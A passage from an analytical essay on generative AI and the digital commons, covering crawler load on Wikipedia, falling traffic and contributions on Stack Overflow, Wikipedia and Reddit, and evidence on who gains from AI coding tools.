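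Wikimedia Enterprise, a paid service for companies that need large amounts of data, moves heavy users onto separate channels and charges them for the extra load. Khattar and Kostakis argue that without such payments, Wikipedia's small donors are unknowingly subsidising private AI models. In November 2025 Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, urged Google, OpenAI and others to stop scraping and pay for the service. Small users can still use it for free, and Wikimedia's *Tech News 2026* (2026) reports that the free allowance for one of the main Enterprise services rose in June 2026 from 5,000 to 50,000 requests a month. Unlike an exclusive contract, charging for load leaves the articles free for everyone else. But a village museum has neither the staff to build such a service nor the fame to attract customers. A lawsuit is also impractical for it, as it is for the open-source projects described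 in Techdirt's *AI Crawlers Are Harming Wikimedia, Bringing Open Source Sites To Their Knees* (2025).

The digital rights group Public Knowledge and Creative Commons proposed a broader settlement in Macpherson and Tumadóttir's October 2026 article. As Werdmuller summarises it, they would treat training as fair use, protect scraping in the public interest, and oppose laws that restrict bots without regard for the public. They also want to change the economics of the web so that publishers have less reason to close. In a September 2026 post, *A Principled Approach as the Sands Shift*, Creative Commons asked how boundaries that protect shared knowledge would differ from enclosure, and conceded that copyright alone cannot strike the balance.

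Downes (2026), in *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use*, rejects the idea of a new bargain because "there was never a 'bargain' to begin with". Downes argues that most people online are just talking to each other and that formal terms would favour institutions over them. That is a good reason to keep legal conditions off ordinary web pages, but an archive's operators can object to a bot knocking it offline without any such bargain. Werdmuller likes the proposals but points out that they don't settle how to pay for open publishing in practice.

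Protecting public-interest scraping would help researchers and archives caught by measures meant for AI firms, but it would not by itself reduce the load on servers. To reduce it, hosts need to know who is sending the requests. Petrillo and Müller note that any bot can claim to be another, so a limit on one may restrict the rest. Wikimedia has asked AI companies to make their systems easy to identify. If they did, a small archive could slow the heaviest crawlers and leave its pages open to readers, search engines and the Internet Archive.

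## When AI answers replace visits and contributions

Slower crawlers would reduce the load on a website's servers but would not bring back its readers. An AI system can fetch an article once, adding almost no load, and use it to answer a thousand people who would otherwise have opened the page.

### How readers sustain a volunteer site

For two decades Wikipedia grew through a loop. Editors wrote articles, search engines sent people to read them, and a few readers became editors or donated after seeing a fundraising banner. These contributions improved the site, which attracted more readers. Tarkowski and Valdelli (2026), in *Wikimedia, the commons, and the new AI knowledge loop*, stress that nobody negotiated this arrangement. Tarkowski works for the think tank Open Future and Valdelli for Wikimedia CH, the Swiss Wikimedia association, which commissioned their paper. Google changed the loop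 on its own from 2012 by showing material from Wikipedia directly in its search results. On the sites that Cloudflare handles, Google crawled about two pages for each visitor it sent in 2020, and 18 by mid-2025.

Free licences exist so that content can spread, but wider use of a site's content can weaken the site. This is the "paradox of reuse". If people read an article through a search engine and no longer visit the site, it may lose the editors and donors who keep the article accurate. Vincent and Pham trace the argument to 2015, when people worried about Google's answer boxes quoting Wikipedia without credit. Adding the credit back was fairly simple, but the first chatbots undid that fix because they answered from training alone, without links. Links returned when chatbots began to search the web.

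Vincent and Pham also distinguish two reasons why a site might lose visits. An AI system may use the site's content without sending visitors back to it, or it may compete for people's time. For example, a coding assistant that had learned only from software manuals could still take questions away from Stack Overflow. Better attribution would help with the first problem but not the second.

A lost visit matters more if the visitor might have contributed. Suppose a site has a million readers a month, and 100 of them edit a page for the first time. If AI answers take away a tenth of the readers at random, the site loses about ten of those first edits. If they take away the same number of readers, but only people who wanted to check a date and would never have edited, the site loses no edits. Traffic falls by the same amount in both cases, so researchers have to count contributions as well as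 visits.

### Which questions left Stack Overflow

Asking a question on Stack Overflow is itself a contribution, because the question and its answers stay online for the next person with the same problem. The site was also an early candidate for replacement because, according to UCLA Anderson Review, its whole function was easy to substitute and many of its users were among the first people to adopt chatbots.

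The best-known early estimate comes from del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, who reported in 2024 that activity on Stack Overflow fell 25 per cent within six months of ChatGPT's release, relative to comparable sites that ChatGPT was less likely to affect. According to *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026), the drop was largest for the most widely used programming languages. Tarkowski and Valdelli report that the site received more than 200,000 questions a month at its peak and had lost over 75 per cent of that volume by early 2025. Vincent and Pham report that by late 2025 questions were down by about 78 per cent on a year earlier.

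Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, examined which kinds of questions disappeared. They randomly sampled 30 questions a day from a five-year period, 54,600 in all, and used an AI model to label each one as basic, intermediate or advanced. The share of basic questions fell from an average of 33.5 per cent before ChatGPT's release to 6.7 per cent three years later. The share of intermediate questions fell from 53 to 35 per cent, while that of advanced questions rose from 15 to 54 per cent. The code in the questions also became more complex, which supports the model's labels.

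These are shares of a shrinking total. Before ChatGPT, about 33 of every 100 questions were basic and 15 were advanced. If the total fell by three-quarters, the remaining 25 would include fewer than two basic questions and about 13 advanced ones. If it fell by 90 per cent, only about five advanced questions would remain. Advanced questions therefore make up a larger share of the site's questions, but people probably ask fewer of them than before.

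Han and colleagues also conclude that easy questions declined almost entirely on topics the site already covered well, where a model has the most material to learn from. Their evidence for this is weaker. After ChatGPT's release, the weekly trend in the share of basic questions fell by 0.13 percentage points for the most common topic tags and by 0.11 points for the rarest. The two figures are close and differ mainly in that the second is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. A comparison of 30 programming languages supports their idea better, because the more popular languages changed more.

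Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, sorted individual users by what they had posted in the year before ChatGPT's release and followed them for a year afterwards. Those who had mostly asked questions now asked fewer and answered more. Their answers read more like ChatGPT's, and askers accepted a smaller share of them. Those who had mostly answered questions now answered fewer, though askers accepted a larger share of their answers.

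Some of this may come from how Kim and colleagues formed the groups. Someone who posted almost only questions one year will tend to post a more ordinary mix the next, with or without ChatGPT. The fall in answers from established experts is still worrying, because a question-and-answer site can survive losing many casual visitors more easily than losing the people who know the answers.

### Whether losing easy questions is a loss

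Many easy questions repeat old ones. A beginner who asks a chatbot how to reverse a list gets an answer in seconds, and no expert has to explain it again. The old answers remain online for anyone who prefers them. On this view, chatbots have taken over Stack Overflow's most tedious work and left its users the questions that need a human answer.

This is a good argument about questions the archive already covers, but some easy questions are new. When an update to a program changes a common command, the first person to ask about it in public gets an answer that everyone else can find. Kim and colleagues point out that a private conversation with an AI system isn't added to a searchable archive or checked by other users. A thousand people might each get the same wrong answer without anyone correcting it where the others could see.

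Easy questions also bring in newcomers. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* cites evidence that newer users account for most of the decline, while experienced contributors have stayed active. Such a site can look healthier for years, with harder questions and more expert answers, while it runs out of newcomers to replace its experts. Vincent and Pham add that exceptionally valuable contributions depend partly on luck, so fewer contributors will produce fewer of them.

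It is hard to know how many of the missing beginners would have become regular contributors. About 95 per cent of the users Kim and colleagues studied had posted fewer than ten questions and answers in the year before ChatGPT, so most of the beginners probably would not have. Losing a typical easy question therefore does the commons very little harm, but losing nearly all of them is more serious because the few beginners who would have stayed leave too.

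### Wikipedia has lost readers, but not clearly editors

Human visits to Wikipedia are falling. Tarkowski and Valdelli report that page views by people were 8 per cent lower in 2025 than in 2024, and 11.7 per cent lower on average in the first five months of 2026. People viewed 12.4 billion pages in May 2026, the lowest monthly figure since Wikimedia began collecting this data in 2015. The share of human traffic from search engines fell from 48 per cent in 2022 to 36 per cent in 2025, and virtually all of the lost traffic is due to fewer visits from Google.

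That shows that fewer readers came through Google, but not why. Such visits also fall when people get their information from videos or ask ChatGPT instead. Wikimedia Deutschland's *The Challenge of Generative AI* (2026) lists social media and shorter attention spans among the other causes.

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, isolated the effect of Google's AI Overviews, which are AI-written answers placed above the search results. Google began showing them to everyone in the United States in May 2024 but did not make them standard in Germany or France until 2025. This delay allowed the researchers to compare about half a million English Wikipedia articles with the German versions of the same articles.

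Before the change, the average English article in this sample received 4,222 visits a month from search engines. From May to December 2024, it received 3,559, or 84.3 per cent of the earlier number. Visits to the German versions also fell, from 624 to 557, or 89.2 per cent of the earlier number, although most of their readers were not yet seeing AI Overviews. The English percentage is 5.45 per cent lower than the German one, and that gap is the estimated effect of AI Overviews. A comparison with French articles gives 4.8 per cent. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate the loss at about 100 million visits a month.

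An earlier version of their study put the fall at about 15 per cent, a figure that Zhang, Cui and Zhang (2026) cite in *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem*. The new estimate is much smaller, but it averages over many people who never saw an AI Overview. Only about 40 per cent of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, and Google showed the summaries for only some searches. The effect was probably larger for searches that showed a summary. As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis with a false launch date of March 2024 and found no significant fall.

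Chatbots may have separately reduced Wikipedia's readership. *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (Lyu, Siderius and colleagues, 2025) measured how closely 2,206 popular and fairly new Wikipedia pages matched encyclopedia articles that the model behind the early ChatGPT wrote on the same subjects. If people were replacing Wikipedia with ChatGPT, pages that the model could imitate well should have lost more readers than the rest. In their first six months online, those pages had about 29,000 fewer views a month than the comparison with other pages would predict.

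However, the gap opened because views of the other pages rose, while views of the pages that ChatGPT could imitate hardly changed. The model's training data also ended in September 2021, and every page counted in the six-month result after ChatGPT's launch dates from mid-2022 or later. The training data may have covered some of these pages' subjects, but it could not have included the pages themselves. The gap could therefore reflect which kinds of new subject attracted readers in 2023, as well as people switching to ChatGPT.

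The evidence on editing is weaker still. Lyu and colleagues estimate about seven fewer edits a month on the pages that ChatGPT could imitate, a borderline statistically significant result, and find no clear effect on older pages. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026) describes the research on Wikipedia as showing mixed effects on reading and muted effects on editing. Lyu and colleagues note that editors may react more slowly than readers. Someone who has edited for ten years is unlikely to stop because page views fell last month, so a shortage of new editors could take a long time to show.

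Tarkowski and Valdelli nonetheless describe Stack Overflow's collapse as "the trajectory awaiting Wikimedia" if it does not act. The comparison is a useful warning but a doubtful forecast, because Stack Overflow loses a contribution whenever someone decides not to ask a question, whereas Wikipedia loses one only if the missing reader would have edited or donated. They also fear that, even without a collapse, Wikipedia will become a "dark commons" that supplies AI products whose users never learn it exists. White similarly thinks the danger is that a few giant companies will end up controlling access to knowledge after starving the projects that made it free, not that more people will get knowledge in new ways.

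### The Reddit study and its 66 placebo dates

The strongest evidence against a general decline comes from Reddit, a discussion site made up of thousands of communities on particular topics. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) compares 26 communities where people ask for facts or procedures, such as legal advice, tax and computer repair, with 90 hobby communities, such as knitting and houseplants. Members of the hobby communities mostly share projects and photographs, which a chatbot cannot replace. Anything that affected Reddit as a whole should have affected both groups.

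They counted posts from December 2021 to May 2022 and again in the same months a year later, just after ChatGPT's release. Posts to the informational communities rose by 5.1 per cent relative to the hobby ones. The margin of error includes zero, so this isn't good evidence of a rise, but the margin excludes any fall larger than 3.4 per cent.

Ibrahim and Zaki then tested their method by pretending that ChatGPT had come out on an earlier date, such as December 2018, and repeating the whole calculation around that date. ChatGPT did not exist then, so any effect the calculation produced had to come from something else. They did this for 66 dates, which they call placebo dates, after the dummy pills in medical trials. They also included two other types of community, those where people seek emotional support and those where people ask questions out of curiosity.

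| Type of community | Change at ChatGPT's launch | Average change at the 66 placebo dates | Range at the placebo dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informational advice | +5% | About 0 | −12% to +10% |
| Emotional support | −2% | +11% | −17% to +27% |
| Curiosity | −18% | −18% | −25% to −10% |

Each figure in the table is relative to the hobby communities. The bottom row shows why placebo dates matter. Communities such as "Explain Like I'm Five" had been losing about 18 per cent of their posts a year for at least five years before ChatGPT's release, and the release made no visible difference to that trend. Without placebo dates, the 18 per cent fall after the release would look like an effect of ChatGPT, because it is highly significant on a standard statistical test and chatbots are very good at answering the kind of questions posted there.

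The top row supports the main finding, because the method showed almost no effect on average at dates when nothing had happened. However, it sometimes showed falls of as much as 12 per cent in informational communities at those dates, which is a reason for some caution about the limit of 3.4 per cent. A real fall of 5 or 6 per cent might have gone unnoticed, but a fall of 25 per cent, like the one on Stack Overflow, would have been very hard to miss.

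Steady totals could also hide a loss of people if AI-written posts had taken the place of theirs. Ibrahim and Zaki checked 274,411 posts with detection software and estimated that AI-written posts had increased by 2 to 3 percentage points more in informational communities than in hobby ones. An increase of about 5 points would be needed to hide a fall of 8 per cent, the smallest reported for Reddit, but the upper end of their margin of error exceeds 5 points under some assumptions. Replies showed no such increase, but the detectors could not recognise replies written by some newer models.

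Their main comparison ends six months after ChatGPT's release, when many people had not yet tried it. In a longer comparison, from 2021–22 to 2024–25, posts to informational communities rose by 24 per cent relative to hobby communities. Google signed a licensing deal with Reddit and launched AI Overviews during the later period, so the rise is weak evidence of ChatGPT's own effect, but it does make a large hidden decline less plausible.

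### What the placebo dates mean for earlier studies

Published estimates of ChatGPT's effect on question-and-answer sites vary widely. Ibrahim and Zaki note that one research team first reported a fall of 2.6 per cent on Stack Overflow and later, in a longer version of the study, an average fall of 14 per cent. Another team found an 8 per cent fall across 17 advice communities on Reddit by comparing them with the same communities a year earlier. But different types of Reddit community were already diverging by more than 8 per cent every year. A study without a suitable comparison group could therefore have mistaken an existing trend for an effect of AI, in either direction.

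Similar trends exist elsewhere. *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange* (2026) covers the network that includes Stack Overflow, and finds that the length of answers on its programming-heavy sites began to change in 2019. *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026) describes a smaller site in the network, for people who build software on the Ethereum blockchain. Questions there fell from 8,316 in 2022 to 873 in 2025. This fall is hard to attribute to chatbots alone, because questions had also fallen by 64 per cent when cryptocurrency prices slumped between 2018 and 2020, and another slump began in 2022. The site's pool of experts had also been shrinking for years.

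This doesn't show that the Stack Overflow estimates are wrong, because placebo dates on Reddit measure drift only in Reddit's communities. Someone would have to run the same test on Stack Overflow to learn how much of the early 25 per cent fall was drift. Han and colleagues ran a similar check on one of their results. They looked for the same shift away from well-covered topics between 2019 and 2022 and did not find it.

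Differences between the two sites also matter. Stack Overflow is meant for precise questions with checkable answers and has strict rules about what people may post, so someone unsure whether a question is allowed may prefer to ask a chatbot. Reddit is more relaxed, and its members often want the judgement of a person who has been through the same thing. A few of the 26 informational communities are for programmers, such as one for people learning Python, but an average over all 26 could hide a decline in those few. Ibrahim and Zaki limit their claim to Reddit.

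### How much of the decline AI caused

AI probably caused most of Stack Overflow's decline since 2022. The decline began soon after ChatGPT appeared, is far larger than the year-to-year change on Reddit, and was steepest for the easy questions and popular programming languages that chatbots handle best. AI's exact share is uncertain because the site might have lost some questions even without AI.

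The best-supported estimate for Wikipedia is that AI Overviews reduced search visits to English articles by about 5 per cent in 2024. The rest of the decline in readers has several plausible causes, including chatbots and video. Google has since extended the summaries to more than 100 countries, so their effect today may well be larger. There is still no good evidence that AI has reduced editing much. Reddit's informational communities have not noticeably declined.

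So not every volunteer site is losing visits and contributions to AI answers, but one important commons has lost most of its new questions. The sites most at risk seem to be those that provide short, checkable answers and depend on the people who come looking for them.

### What links, attribution and retrieval can change

An AI system that retrieves sources can link to them, and Wikimedia has asked a court to treat uncredited retrieval less favourably than training. But links are not enough to restore the cycle in which readers visit a site and some go on to contribute. Wikipedia is among the sources that AI Overviews cite most often, and it still lost visits. Tarkowski and Valdelli cite a Pew study in which only 1 per cent of users who saw an AI summary clicked on a link inside it.

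Links in AI summaries seem to help the linked site more when the summary cannot replace the page. Zhang and colleagues studied how AI Overviews, Google's search summaries, affected more than 100,000 Reddit communities. The summaries can cite ordinary communities but not those marked as unsuitable for work, which served as the comparison group. After AI Overviews expanded to six more countries in August 2024, daily comments in the ordinary communities rose by 12 per cent relative to the comparison group. The gain was more than twice as large in communities where people share experiences as in those where they exchange facts. Someone who wonders what it is like to live in Paris may want to read the whole discussion after seeing a summary, unlike someone who only wants to know the capital of France.

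Google later introduced AI Mode, which lets people ask follow-up questions without leaving the search page. The extra gain in comments for experience-sharing communities then disappeared. A static summary with links may therefore lead people to discussions they would not read if they had a conversational one. The size of these effects is less certain than it appears from the figures, because Ibrahim and Zaki showed that different types of Reddit community can diverge by more than 12 per cent in a year for reasons unrelated to Google. Reddit also has a data-sharing agreement with Google and appears in the summaries unusually often, so a smaller site might not get the same benefit.

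Search companies could also show fewer summaries. In a field experiment by Agarwal and Sen, which Zhang and colleagues cite, AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary search results by 38 per cent. PPC Land, a trade publication on online advertising, reports that people whose summaries were hidden were just as satisfied with their searches as those who saw them. If that holds more widely, diverting at least some of these visits harms websites considerably and benefits searchers very little.

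Attribution can help even when nobody clicks, because a reader who sees Wikipedia's name may remember it when deciding whether to donate. But a name in small print is not a request to correct mistakes, so AI companies could put an invitation to edit next to an answer. Tarkowski and Valdelli suggest that the companies also tell Wikipedia what people ask, which answers get poor ratings and where coverage is thin, so that editors can improve articles even if the people who rely on them never open the page.

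## Who has gained from wider access to coding

Some of the beginners who no longer ask questions on Stack Overflow are still programming, with an AI tool to answer their questions or write the code. Other people who could not program at all now have software they made themselves. Defenders of generative AI say that critics who count only overloaded servers and lost visits leave this benefit out. Their argument has four premises:

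1. The ability to program was scarce.
2. AI tools give some of it to people who lacked it.
3. Many of those people gain from it.
4. Their gain belongs in any judgement of AI's effect on shared knowledge.

Programming was expensive. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Who is using AI to code?* that the United States spends between $637 billion and $1,063 billion a year on coding-related labour. Programmers' own skills were also limited, because each language takes time to learn. Quispe and Xu (2026) note in *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* that a skilled Python developer rarely writes finished software in Rust, another programming language.

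Open-source licences let anyone change the code, but only people who could program were able to. A teacher who can now adapt a free timetable program is able to use that right. Critics are most likely to reject the fourth premise, because a private tool, like the sports club's accounting program, adds nothing to the stock of shared code. The teacher's gain still counts if they share nothing, though it also matters whether such users give anything back.

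### What people without training build

*Vibe coding* means building software by instructing an AI agent, with little or no direct work on the code. *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) describes a student of educational management in Bucharest who had no experience of software development. After taking an online course, she used Google's tool to build an app for managing school trips, which she and her colleagues needed at work. The tool made significant mistakes, but she tested the app and got the bugs corrected without an expert. This case shows that such a project can succeed, but not how often, since case studies seldom cover people who give up.

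Many people are trying to build software with generative AI. Lovable, a service that turns a plain description into a working website, reported about eight million users by early 2026 and some 200,000 projects built or updated each day, according to *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026). The project count includes projects that people abandoned after an hour.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) has better evidence on success, from about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI model read each transcript, inferred the user's occupation where it could, and judged whether the user had achieved what they wanted. A session counted as a "verified success" only if there was also firm evidence, such as passing tests or the user's confirmation. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached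 verified success 34 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for people in other jobs. When Anthropic included partial successes, the figures were 89 and 88 per cent.

Knowing the task mattered more than having a software job. By Anthropic's definition, an accountant who has never used Python can be an expert at a Python task if they know exactly which accounting rules the program must enforce. Users who seemed to be novices at their task reached verified success in 15 per cent of sessions, compared with 28 to 33 per cent for those at intermediate level or above. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without any code 19 per cent of the time, while everyone else did so 5 to 7 per cent of the time. So among people who cannot program, those who know their own field well seem to gain the most.

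Anthropic sells Claude Code, and it could not see whether anyone used the software people made with it. People who choose a coding agent may also be more confident with computers than most. But a gap of only five percentage points between software workers and everyone else still strongly supports the second premise, because a few years ago most people in the other jobs could not have produced the code.

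Complete applications are harder. *Vibe Code Bench* (2026) tested how well AI models could build whole web applications. Only 8.8 per cent of the applications from the five best models earned full marks, and 12.8 per cent scored zero, compared with 73.2 per cent for the five worst models. Newer models have outperformed all of these since the results appeared in March, so current failure rates are probably lower.

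### Security, understanding and upkeep

An application can do everything its owner asked for and still be unsafe. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) found broken access control in 64 per cent of the applications it examined, meaning that the software fails to check whether a user is allowed to see or change something. A stranger might be able to read children's medical details stored in an app for school trips, for example. Small private tools are not necessarily safe either. The smallest applications had 2.13 vulnerabilities each on average, compared with 12.38 for the largest, but they had almost four times as many per thousand lines of code.

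Human programmers make these mistakes too, so the figures do not prove that AI writes less secure code than people do. However, a professional may catch the mistakes. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) explains that when an agent delivers a whole application, its default choices about logins and data checks become the application's security, often without anyone reading the code. A user can ask for better security in the prompt with almost no effort, but has to know to ask.

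Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026), in *From Prompting to Verification*, surveyed 162 people who vibe code, divided equally between non-developers, novice developers and professionals. All three groups had similar opinions of the code's strengths and weaknesses, but they differed in how they dealt with the weaknesses. About 45 per cent of professionals said they always checked the code before using it, and only non-developers said they never did. Less experienced people also had more trouble understanding the code when something went wrong, and tended to ask the AI again rather than fix the problem themselves. Fawzy and colleagues call vibe coding "partially democratising" because it spreads the ability to make software more widely than the ability to judge it.

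Even people trained in coding understand a program less well when an agent writes it for them. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), computer science students used either an agent or a chatbot to write a program and then had to extend it. The agent's users needed about half as many prompts as the chatbot's users to write the program (5.8 on average against 11.6), but more to extend it (6.8 against 4.7). They also understood their code less well and found it harder to build on. The students had more than five years of coding experience on average, so someone with none would probably understand even less.

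That matters only if the agent cannot do the later work by itself, and in 2025 it often could not. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) cites an observer's account of one user who pasted 31 error messages in a row back into the tool without reading them. Agents have improved since then. Anthropic found that the share of Claude Code sessions spent on fixing broken code fell from 33 to 19 per cent in seven months, although some of that fall may have come from people using the tool for other kinds of work.

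Projects with experienced developers have also had trouble with upkeep. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) studied open-source projects that adopted Cursor, an AI coding tool. The projects produced code faster at first, but the gain disappeared by the third month, while the added complexity remained. An owner who has never read the code is less able to notice this.

Some drawbacks of wider access are visible only across many projects. In *One Tool, One Taste?*, 73 graduate students each used Lovable to build a website for a different real business. The sites tended to look alike, and the students did not notice. A business may still be much better off with an ordinary website than with none.

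The third premise is therefore strongest for software that only its maker uses and that holds nothing sensitive. A home-made recipe organiser that breaks inconveniences only its owner, but a home-made booking system that leaks customers' addresses harms people who had no part in building it.

### Which professionals gain

Professional programmers could already code, so their gains are evidence of a different kind of access, the ability to do more with their skill or use it in unfamiliar areas. Studies disagree about how much they gain and whether more experienced programmers gain more.

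| Who and when | Average effect of AI | Difference by experience |
|---|---|---|
| Developers at three companies, early coding assistant | 26% more tasks completed | Less experienced people gained more |
| Python developers on GitHub, to the end of 2024 | 3.6% more recorded changes to code | 6.2% for senior developers, no clear gain for early-career ones |
| Experienced open-source developers, early 2025 | Tasks took 19% longer | Everyone was experienced |
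| Engineers at Microsoft, early 2026 | 24% more merged pull requests | Junior engineers and senior managers gained most |

The 26 per cent gain comes from *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, in which Cui, Demirer and colleagues combined three field experiments involving 4,867 developers. MIT Sloan identifies the employers as Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 10.3 points, which implies a likely range of about 6 to 46 per cent. Quispe and Xu class the tool as first-generation assistance, meaning it suggests code for a developer to accept, place and run. The result is good evidence that such assistance helped newer employees, but it does not measure the effect of agents.

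Daniotti and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise AI-written Python functions and applied it to more than 30 million changes by about 160,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for hosting code. They then compared each developer's output at times of lower and higher AI use. The newest users relied on AI for 37 per cent of their code and the most experienced for 27 per cent, but only senior developers produced measurably more when they used AI more. The researchers suggest that senior developers interpret AI-written code faster and spot its mistakes sooner.

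This does not necessarily contradict the company experiments. The two studies measured different outcomes, completed tasks at work and recorded changes to open-source projects. A junior employee also has colleagues who set suitable tasks and review the results, while someone who has just joined GitHub may not. Beginners may therefore need support from other people to gain much from AI.

The slowdown of 19 per cent comes from a 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR asked 16 experienced developers to list tasks on their own open-source projects, then randomly allowed or forbade AI for each one. The margin of error ran from 2 to 39 per cent. The result describes tools from February to June 2025, though critics of AI coding still quote it.

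METR began a second experiment that August, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In February 2026, METR (2026) reported that tasks took 18 per cent less time with AI for developers who had also been in the original trial, and 4 per cent less for new recruits. Both margins of error include zero. These estimates probably understate the benefit, because some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI, and 30 to 50 per cent of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and found a speedup of 6 per cent overall and 12 per cent on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. This supports METR's suspicion that AI would have helped most on the missing tasks.

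Developers' own estimates are far higher. In METR's survey of May 2026, 349 technical workers reported a median speedup of three times, and said AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. The lower figure for value makes sense, because people use AI for things they would not otherwise have bothered to do. Both figures may be too high, since participants in the 2025 trial overestimated AI's effect on their time by 40 percentage points. Transcripts from seven METR employees implied that AI made some of their tasks 1.5 to 13 times faster, but METR considers this only a soft upper limit because the transcripts cover only the tasks that people gave to the agent.

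*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026), the most recent large study, also found a substantial gain. It estimated that Microsoft engineers who began using Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI in January 2026 merged 24 per cent more pull requests than they would have without the agents, based on a comparison with colleagues who adopted neither tool. The gain lasted through the four months of the study and was in addition to any from the older AI tools the engineers already had. The researchers also tested a placebo adoption date three months earlier and found no effect. But engineers chose whether to adopt the tools, and a merged pull request may be small or badly designed. The researchers acknowledge that all three of them work for Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools.

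More output can also bring more repair work. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a research review, reports on a panel of 22,000 developers whose individual gains persisted into May 2026. Over the same period, review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster than those gains.

Coding agents also seem to help programmers work in unfamiliar languages. Quispe and Xu tracked 5,346 developers on GitHub, who had worked in an average of 0.9 programming languages a month before adopting Claude Code. In the month of adoption, that number rose by 2.5. About two-thirds of the rise remained when the researchers excluded every change that Claude had helped to write. Specialists started using two to three times as many new languages as generalists who had been equally active. The cause is uncertain, because developers may install Claude Code when they start a project in a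 new language. Quispe and Xu also stress that developers who can now deliver a project in Rust have not necessarily learned to write Rust.

The 2025 slowdown no longer applies to current tools, and the gains from early assistants are a poor guide to how much today's tools help. There is now good evidence that experienced people gain. It is still unclear whether beginners gain as much, partly because most of the studies that include them took place inside large companies.

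### Who is left out

By the end of 2024, AI wrote about 29 per cent of the new Python functions that American developers uploaded to GitHub. An earlier version of the study by Daniotti and colleagues (2025) put the share at 30.1 per cent in the United States, 24.3 per cent in Germany, 23.2 per cent in France, 21.6 per cent in India, 15.4 per cent in Russia and 11.7 per cent in China. OpenAI and Anthropic block access from China and Russia, which probably explains part of the gap, although many people there get round the block. The Chinese figure is less reliable because many Chinese programmers use another hosting site, Gitee.

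These shares are two years old and cover only people in six countries who already program. Daniotti and colleagues call for research on countries at other income levels. Until that research is done, nobody can say how much of the gain reaches people in the poorest countries. Worldwide totals such as Lovable's eight million users do not show this because they are not broken down by country or income.

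Price is an obvious barrier. AI companies often charge by the token, a fragment of text, and Murphy-Hill and colleagues quote a price of $5 per million tokens for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. If building a small application took ten million tokens, it would cost $50, which is a trivial expense for a software company but five days' pay for someone who earns $10 a day. Open-weight models avoid that charge, but the user needs a powerful computer or has to pay someone else to run the model.

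Language is less of a barrier than it was. The student in Bucharest wrote her specification in Romanian, the tool replied in Romanian, and the app's menus are in Romanian. Many languages have much less text online for a model to learn from, so the case study goes too far in concluding that this would probably work in any language. Users also have to explain what they want. *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* (2026) found that people who write well and people who have done well in computer science are better at vibe coding. People with the least schooling may therefore gain the least, even where the tools are free.

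Colleagues also make a difference. Every engineer in the Microsoft adoption study could use Copilot CLI, but the odds of trying it were more than three times as high in departments where over a quarter of an engineer's peers already used it as in departments where none did. This may be because similar people work together, but it is also easier to learn a tool from someone at the next desk. A person working alone in a town with few programmers can use the same software but has much less help.

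### Antirez's approval and other authors' objections

In a January 2026 post, antirez welcomes the use of his code in training, mainly because it helps more people to program. He also describes his own gains. Claude Code wrote a 700-line library in five minutes, and took about 20 minutes to reproduce changes to Redis that he had made over the previous weeks. He also found that work on neglected open-source projects had become worthwhile again.

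Antirez made these gains as an expert who had a design document for Redis and could tell at once whether the result was right. According to the post, success depends on having a clear mental picture of the problem. His experience is good evidence that AI helps a leading programmer, but the case for wider access depends on gains for people like the student in Bucharest.

Other free software developers would rather withdraw their code from training. *Histomat of F/OSS* (2026), an essay replying to one of them, largely shares antirez's view and doubts that withdrawal can work, because OpenAI and Anthropic have already copied what they need. This is a strong practical objection, but people can have a fair complaint about something that nobody can now undo. Some developers published their code on condition that anyone who copied it gave credit or shared the result on the same terms. The programmers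 who sued over Copilot made this kind of complaint, and the fact that more people can now build apps does not answer it.

Antirez cannot give permission on their behalf. If a publisher reprints an anthology without asking and nine poets in ten are delighted, the others still have whatever complaint they had, since each poet can speak only for their own poem. Antirez is also unusually well placed to welcome the change, as a famous programmer who could afford to leave a job in 2020 to write a novel. In the same post, antirez worries about programmers who will lose their jobs and calls for governments that will support them. In July 2026, he explained that he keeps writing about AI to soften the change for people who are less prepared for it, many of them younger.

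His approval refutes the claim that training wrongs everyone whose code it uses. It also helps explain why authors disagree about whether they have received a fair return. When a teacher builds an app, someone who published code so that more people could make software has got part of what they wanted, while someone who published it in exchange for credit has not.

Even antirez is "scared about the centralization" of AI. He took comfort in open-weight models, especially Chinese ones, which lagged behind the best closed models but still competed with them. By July he was developing open-source software that lets people run such models on their own computers.

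## Whether access through a company's service gives back to the commons

Antirez's fear of centralisation applies to most of the people who have recently started to build software. They use a model that runs on a company's computers, under terms the company can change. Many of them gain a great deal, but their gains do not necessarily benefit the commons.

Three tests help to separate the two kinds of benefit:

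- **Reach:** how many people can use the thing, and at what price.
- **Permanence:** whether anyone can withdraw access to it.
- **Publication:** whether the new knowledge people produce with it becomes public.

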